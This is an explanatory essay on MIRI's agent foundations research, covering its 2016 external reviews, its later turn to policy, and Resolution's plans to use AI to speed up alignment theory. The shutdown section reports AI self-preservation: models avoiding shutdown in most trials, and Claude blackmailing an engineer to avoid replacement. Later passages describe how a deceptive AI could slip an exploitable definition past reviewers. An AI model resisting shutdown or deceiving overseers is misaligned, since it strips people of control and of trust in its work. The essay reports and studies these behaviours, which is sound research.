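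| Subject of the work | Reviews by advisers or staff | External reviews | Reviews published |
|---|---|---|---|
| A theorem prover that reasons about its own proofs | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Optimal predictors (a draft) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Inductive coherence | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Learning when answers arrive late | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Logical induction | 2 | 0 | 0 |

People quote different totals because they count different things. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains nine reviews, because it leaves out unpublished work and one adviser did not agree to publication. One discrepancy remains: the funder commissioned eight external reviewers, but its allocation of papers accounts for only seven reviews. The most important gap is in the last row, where no outsider assessed logical induction because MIRI had asked the funder to keep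 it confidential.

The theorem prover impressed people most. It lets a program reason about a proof-checking program, which in turn checks proofs about another proof-checking program, and so on to any chosen depth. The external reviewer knew of no earlier general-purpose system that could do this, and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project. But nobody had yet used the prover to verify a program that updates itself. The adviser who expected real agents to rely on heuristics called the prover the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it less promising for safety than most research.

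Reviewers were less enthusiastic about *Inductive Coherence*. One external reviewer noted that its algorithm ran in doubly exponential time, and suspected that nobody could ever tell how close a given estimate was to its final value. Another wanted to see natural examples where the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not. An adviser objected that a guarantee about eventual behaviour allows almost anything in the meantime. For example, the algorithm could assign probability 1 to a statement it had not proved, as long as it would revise that probability given more computing time.

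That adviser preferred work like double Q-learning, which corrects a fault in ordinary Q-learning. Ordinary Q-learning values a situation by the highest estimate among the available actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. Suppose two actions are both really worth 0, and each estimate is equally likely to be 1 or −1. The higher of the two is 1 three times out of four, so on average the algorithm values the situation at 0.5. Double Q-learning keeps two independent sets of estimates. It uses one to choose the action and the other to value it, so the average in this example is 0. Researchers had tried this in deep networks, and it improved performance. The adviser saw this as what good research on reasoning should look like, because researchers had found a specific bias in a system that people actually use.

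The paper on late answers received the worst reviews. One external reviewer found gaps in the main proof and thought an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks. The other thought a competent graduate student could do so in a day or two.

### How Soares answered

Soares conceded that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor the paper on late answers was compelling alone, and said they were interesting because they were hard to combine. Before the reviews, he had put the chance that external reviewers would call the first paper good at 20%, and the second at 8%, but had written that he would be quite surprised if anyone found the second incorrect. After the review, his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications to repair the proof.

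A reviewer had asked why the paper did not use a standard method that weights forecasters by their past success. Soares replied that the paper included an example designed to make that method fail. In the example, a single coin flip determines every answer in a long run, and the answers arrive only when the run is over. After a run of 1s, the method gives nearly all the weight to a forecaster that always says 1, even though a new flip determines the next run.

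On speed, he answered that earlier ideal methods of prediction could not run at all, so "doubly exponential" here mainly meant "computable", which was progress. He was content to leave work like double Q-learning to machine learning specialists. As an example of what MIRI had found by working on other problems, he cited a result about programs that can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma without being identical or open to exploitation.

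Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on its research agenda, and tentatively concluded that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. Open Philanthropy's advisers thought the reviewed work was about what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, a third of the yearly sum it had considered, partly because MIRI had done so much to draw attention to the alignment problem.

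A year later Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's research had a real chance of proving extremely valuable. The first verdict had therefore depended partly on which papers the outsiders saw. The second deserves limited weight because it rested largely on one person's opinion. Neither Dewey's published assessment that year nor the advisers' general view treated logical induction as settling whether the research was relevant.

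### The disagreement behind the reviews

Soares traced most of the dispute to disagreement over how hard it is to align AI without a principled understanding of it, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first, so better papers could not have resolved all of it. Someone who expects alignment to fail without that understanding will fund research with a small chance of producing it, while someone who expects alignment to be manageable without it will prefer work like double Q-learning.

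On the second question, the advisers have so far looked right. They had strongly agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Ten years later, the most capable systems are neural networks, agent foundations has produced no rival to them, and MIRI has changed course. MIRI was spending only about $2 million a year, however, so this was a small test of what basic research can do. The question of difficulty is still open. Developers have made current models behave fairly well without a theory of how those models reason, but Soares's pessimism was about systems smarter than people.

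### Whether any of it has reached deployed systems

The shutdown problem has had some influence on how researchers test AI. *ShutdownMod* (2026), which presents a method for turning any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, cites the 2015 paper and Thornley. These citations show that its designers knew the theory, but not that they needed the theorems to design the test.

Thorstad describes the most thorough test so far, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave 13 models a series of mathematics problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction overrode all others cut its rate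 to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining either how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

The models' situation resembles the one in the theory, because a shutdown would have stopped them from finishing their task. But clearer instructions worked, whereas the theory would have suggested a compensating reward. Similarly, when Claude blackmailed an engineer to avoid replacement, Anthropic responded with new training examples, and Kutasov and colleagues' account does not involve utility indifference.

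Neither Thorstad nor Nayebi names a deployed system that uses utility indifference or any of its successors. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because companies do not publish everything about how they train their models. Nayebi explains how a developer could build the five scores into a language model, for example by measuring obedience as the probability that the model will stop on command. Logical induction is further from use, since nobody can run the algorithm on a problem of practical size. Soares reported that its early benefit was some new ideas in decision theory, another part of agent foundations.

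## Whether there is time for groundwork, and whether AI can supply it

Whether putting formal groundwork first would delay AI development, and by how much, depends on how long each takes. Suppose theorists need another 30 years, but companies will have smarter-than-human systems in five. Anyone who insists on finishing the groundwork first then has to persuade the world to wait 25 years. If they fail, developers will go ahead without the theory. If the theorists need only three years, developers won't have to wait.

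Nobody knows when AGI will arrive or when the theoretical groundwork will be finished. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast put AGI nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one of them expected it to take 52. The best evidence on how long the groundwork will take is what happened when MIRI tried to finish the theory before AGI arrived.

### The research that MIRI gave up

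Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, still thought it very possible to clear up enough confusion, and pass the understanding on to developers, before anyone built AGI. But he called haste essential, because developers don't need the theory to build it. Evolution produced human intelligence by trial and error, without any theory, and companies might build AGI the same way.

MIRI had already tried to go faster. In 2017 it began a second line of research, which included writing software to test its ideas and looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small changes that reduce their errors. MIRI wanted the alternative to be as widely applicable but much easier to understand and align. Its earlier work had depended on a rare kind of mathematician, but good engineers could contribute to the new work, so MIRI hoped to speed it up by hiring.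 It kept most of the results secret.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quotes Soares as saying the project had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard or the underlying theory was wrong. Part of the problem was that the work was going too slowly, and he reasoned that a field with a deadline should drop such work and look for something with a real chance of affecting the first AGI systems. He was no more hopeful about other people's methods.

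MIRI published so little of this research that outsiders cannot tell which of the three explanations is right. The failure is therefore weak evidence against putting theory first in general. It is better evidence that theoretical work is slow, since almost four years of well-funded research had not produced foundations that MIRI's leaders believed in.

### From theory to a treaty

In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, gave two main reasons. First, MIRI had less hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. Second, politicians and the public had turned out to be more willing to listen. At a forum in the US Senate in 2023, the majority leader had opened by asking the guests how likely they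 thought AI was to cause doomsday.

MIRI now wanted governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it drastically better. This is close to a policy version of the ordering claim, with the delay made explicit. One staff member dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that its theoretical experience could help regulators write safety standards.

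At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted with its agent foundations team. MIRI praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that such research would produce significant results soon enough. Its leaders had considered giving the team a different focus or keeping it as a separately funded group. That August, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. By December, MIRI (2024) considered an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely unless governments suspended frontier AI research.

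A commenter on the June announcement asked why an organisation that wanted a pause would stop supporting the research that a pause is for. Someone replying for MIRI said that it still sponsored some alignment research and was glad the team's work existed, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in this kind to keep funding it. Another reason, given in the January statement, is that Soares and Yudkowsky think people should not attempt technical alignment at their present level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make humans smarter. On that view, the groundwork still comes first, but today's theorists should not be the ones to do it.

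MIRI has continued in this direction. In 2025 Soares and Yudkowsky published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI (2025) said it still did a small amount of in-house alignment research. Its median budget for 2026 included $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, most of it on governance. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced a news channel called AI StopWatch. In October 2026, according to Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement*, Soares put the chance that AI will cause human extinction within ten years at more than 50%. He wanted to halt the training of general-purpose systems and direct research to narrower uses instead, such as cancer treatment and safer self-driving cars.

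### Waiting, or using what works now

If the theory has to come first and will be late, the natural response is to slow AI down. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) set out MIRI's proposal for doing so, in which countries would ban dangerous AI research and verify that others had stopped it too. They believe the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today. But they acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective the longer countries wait.

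People who agree on slowing down may want very different delays. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), told Reed (2026) that he expects superintelligence in roughly two to three years, though it could take 10 to 20. He would like a long international slowdown, but he also sees a use for a pause of a few months just before a company trains a very dangerous model. Developers could spend those months on safety, and might switch to safer methods that run two to ten times slower. A pause of that length would help engineers who already have such methods, but it would be far too short for a theory that needs decades. In a series of lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Paul Christiano says that people should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and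 risk management to stop later, when it matters most. His reason for delay does not depend on finishing a theory of agency.

The opposing response is to do whatever works on the systems that exist. Irving describes the leading companies' plans as a mixture of training models to have good character, using models to help supervise other models, and watching closely for bad behaviour. He thinks this could work but that nobody has a strong argument that it will, because all the evidence comes from models that are not superintelligent. He recalls that in about 2022, DeepMind had a chatbot that had learned to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. The team could see the fault and correct it, but Irving expects the move beyond human ability to be a much bigger change than the move from answering factual questions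 to writing poetry.

The choice between theory and engineering depends on how much time there is. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that a finished theory would remove 80% of the danger but has only a 5% chance of being ready in time, while better training and monitoring would remove 20% and have a 60% chance. On average, the theory removes 4% of the danger and the engineering removes 12%. If a delay raised the theory's chance to 30%, its average would rise to 24%. So theorists have a particular reason to want a delay, and people who expect no delay have a reason to prefer engineering. But Soares would object to the 20%. If training and monitoring do almost nothing to make a superintelligent system safer, theory is the better choice even with a 5% chance of being ready in time.

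AI is advancing so quickly that theorists' work is late, but they could also hope that this speed might help them catch up. ARIA had the same hope when it turned to tools that AI could use.

### Resolution

In June 2026 researchers from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a group that applies singular learning theory to alignment, launched a non-profit called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. Irving is its chief scientist. Another founder, Daniel Murfet, left a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. The founders aim to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the launch in issue 461 of his newsletter *Import AI*, arguing that people need better alignment methods before AI systems start building large parts of their successors.

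Before anyone trains a superintelligence, Resolution wants principled reasons to expect that an AI that behaves well in tests will also behave well in situations that nobody can test. Its founders write that people would ideally prove a design safe before building it, but will probably have to settle for much less. They therefore plan to run many theoretical and experimental projects in parallel, any of which might fail.

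One of these projects concerns debate, a method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a judge who may know much less than they do. Theorists try to prove that, with enough training and data, the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level. They do not expect to prove this for neural networks, so their proofs rely on assumptions about training. Experimenters then try to make real training fit those assumptions as closely as they can. Other theorists have to ask where practical training ends up, because a method is useless if it is safe only at a point that training never reaches.

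The founders also think that theory makes research easier to automate. AI systems can already run experiments and do some mathematics, so the difficulty is telling real progress from apparent progress across many results. Experiments and attempted proofs can both help reject bad ideas. Suppose AI systems propose 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good. If experiments pass all the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, 109 ideas remain. If attempted proofs then remove 80% of the remaining bad ideas, the ten good ones are among about 30, which a small team could examine carefully.

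This calculation assumes that the two tests fail independently. If an AI misunderstands what "harmless" means, it may design an experiment and state a theorem around the same misunderstanding, and the idea will pass both tests. Resolution plans to have models from different developers check one another, which should help unless those models share the misunderstanding.

Resolution has since received a grant of $160 million from Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The base grant is $108 million, including a small budget for supporting outside research. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. The whole grant process took six weeks. The same funder gave MIRI $3.75 million in 2017, and the base grant alone is about 15 times what MIRI spent in 2025. Much more money is now available for theory, but most of it will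 not go to agent foundations.

### The old team and its doubts

Some of the researchers MIRI let go now work at Resolution. Its agent foundations team, made up of Jeremy Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni, intends to continue in the spirit of MIRI's. The team is studying what concepts are, what makes it reasonable for one agent to trust another, and whether game theory could have better foundations.

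Gillen, in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, argues that people who build AI, unlike most engineers, cannot reason precisely about situations they have never seen. He thinks this has to change before anyone can safely build a superintelligence. But he expects that this work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon, and he generally ranks delaying or stopping the AI race above technical research. He says he is continuing because he sees value in gradually adding to what people know.

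Gillen does not know how much AI will speed up the team's research, though the chance to find out is one of his reasons for joining Resolution. He worried that an organisation devoted to automating research might help make AI more capable, and so leave less time for groundwork. His best guess is that Resolution will use existing AI abilities without improving them.

Even if he is right about Resolution, other people are automating AI research too. In his lectures, Christiano expects AI to start speeding up AI research as it has already sped up mathematics, and to bring much faster gains within a year or two. Suppose theorists need 20 years to finish the theory and developers need five to build dangerous systems. If AI makes both groups four times faster, the theory takes five years and the dangerous systems take 15 months, so the theory is still late. To catch up, theorists have to gain more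 from AI than developers do. They might, if proofs are easier to automate than other research, but developers have far more money to spend on computing.

### Problems that someone had already stated

AI systems have begun to settle questions that mathematicians had left open for decades. Resolution's founders give the Erdős unit distance conjecture as a dramatic example. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give $n-1$ such pairs, and a suitably scaled grid gives more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could make the number grow much faster than $n$. AI has now disproved this.

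The founders describe the successes on Erdős problems as full automation. People developed the system interactively, then left it to run by itself on a large set of well-defined problems.

These results are strong evidence that AI can help theorists once they have an exact question. Erdős had stated his long before, and everyone agreed on what would count as an answer. Much of agent foundations does not yet have such questions. In 2018 Soares gave the example of Deep Blue, which nobody expects to take over the world because it reasons only about a chessboard. A hunter-gatherer who believes that spirits fill the forest is somehow reasoning about the real world. Some of the dangers of AI seem to begin only when a system does the same, but Soares could not say exactly what the difference is, and AI cannot prove a theorem about it until someone does.

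### Whether AI can help to find the question

Muehlhauser thought people were bad at this step from philosophy to mathematics. Writing for MIRI in 2013, he gave an example that seemed to have gone well. In the 1980s Douglas Hofstadter had argued that perfectly rational players in a prisoner's dilemma should cooperate, because each can expect the other to reason in the same way. Researchers took two or three decades to turn most of this idea into theorems about programs that read each other's code.

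So far there is little evidence that AI can do this groundwork faster. Resolution gives no example, though it would have every reason to advertise one. Its founders write that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that AI systems do not yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. They expect their own automation to look more like ordinary work with a coding assistant, in which people and machines build something up gradually, than like the automated work on Erdős's problems. The results that Dantas and colleagues reported also give little reason for optimism, since the translations from English into a formal planning language were poor even though the language already existed. Newer models may do better.

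If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest limits the total gain. Let $f$ be the share of a project that consists of proving things already stated, and let AI make that share $s$ times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

If proofs make up 60% of the work in a 30-year project and AI does them 100 times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of about 2.5 and still takes about 12 years. Making the proofs instantaneous would hardly shorten it further, because the other 40% of the work, finding the right questions, would still take 12 years.

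The formula may be too pessimistic, because it treats the two kinds of work as separate. RESI, the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence, is a non-profit founded by cryptographers and other researchers who want to make vague ideas in AI safety precise, as cryptographers did in their own field. They expect definitions and constructions to develop together, as in cryptography, where a new protocol may reveal the right concept and an impossibility result may show that the problem needs restating. An AI that quickly finds proofs and counterexamples could therefore help with the definitions too.

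In the shutdown problem, for example, an AI given the equations for utility indifference might have found in minutes that the agent would leave a loose wire unrepaired, along with a dozen other odd consequences. But somebody had to see that this was a mistake, because the equations don't include the standard that a cooperative agent ought to repair the wire. AI might make each round of proposing and rejecting a definition much shorter, but people would still have to judge each result.

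### What people can safely hand over

Soares and Fallenstein anticipated much of this. One criterion for including a problem in their 2014 agenda was that people could not safely leave it to early AI systems. They explained that delegating a crucial task is risky before people understand exactly what the task is. Someone who knows probability theory can ask a machine for a better way to approximate the theory's rules, and check the answer against those rules. Before the theory existed, they could only have asked for something like "find good ways to revise how confident you are about claims", and there would have been no agreed way to tell whether the machine had succeeded.

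The same difference affects how much people have to trust the AI. A simple program can check the proof of an exactly stated theorem, so people do not need to trust the AI that wrote it. But if an AI proposes a definition of "harmless" or "under human control", they have to trust it at least until they have examined the definition carefully themselves. A deceptive system could offer a definition that fits every example people think of but leaves out the case it intends to exploit, and the theorems that followed from that definition would still all be correct.

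The problem is milder with honest systems, but Resolution is still not confident that automation will work in time, because language models make mistakes, and mistakes of judgement can be very hard to catch. Its founders argue that if AGI is possible then automated alignment research must be possible too, but not necessarily before the systems doing it have become misaligned. Theorists would get the most help from systems that are good enough to find new ideas but too weak, or too well behaved, to mislead people about them. Nobody knows whether the period when such systems are available has begun or how long it will last.

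The 2014 agenda allowed for delegation. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that people need not solve every part of the problem in advance if they can sufficiently trust the research done by early smarter-than-human systems. They wanted theorists to concentrate on what people must understand to build a first system reliable enough for this. That would make the groundwork smaller, but what remains is the part AI can least safely supply, because people need it to decide whether to trust the AI.

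When MIRI dropped its team in 2024, one commenter recalled drafting an open letter against the decision, arguing that this kind of research should be ready for when AI could help with it. Exactly stated problems are the obvious place to start. Resolution's founders say that work on heuristic arguments, which aims to estimate what a network will do without waiting for rare failures, has already produced conjectures in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. People or AI systems with no background in alignment could try to prove or refute these conjectures now. Theorists would then have to work out whether the results apply to a real network.
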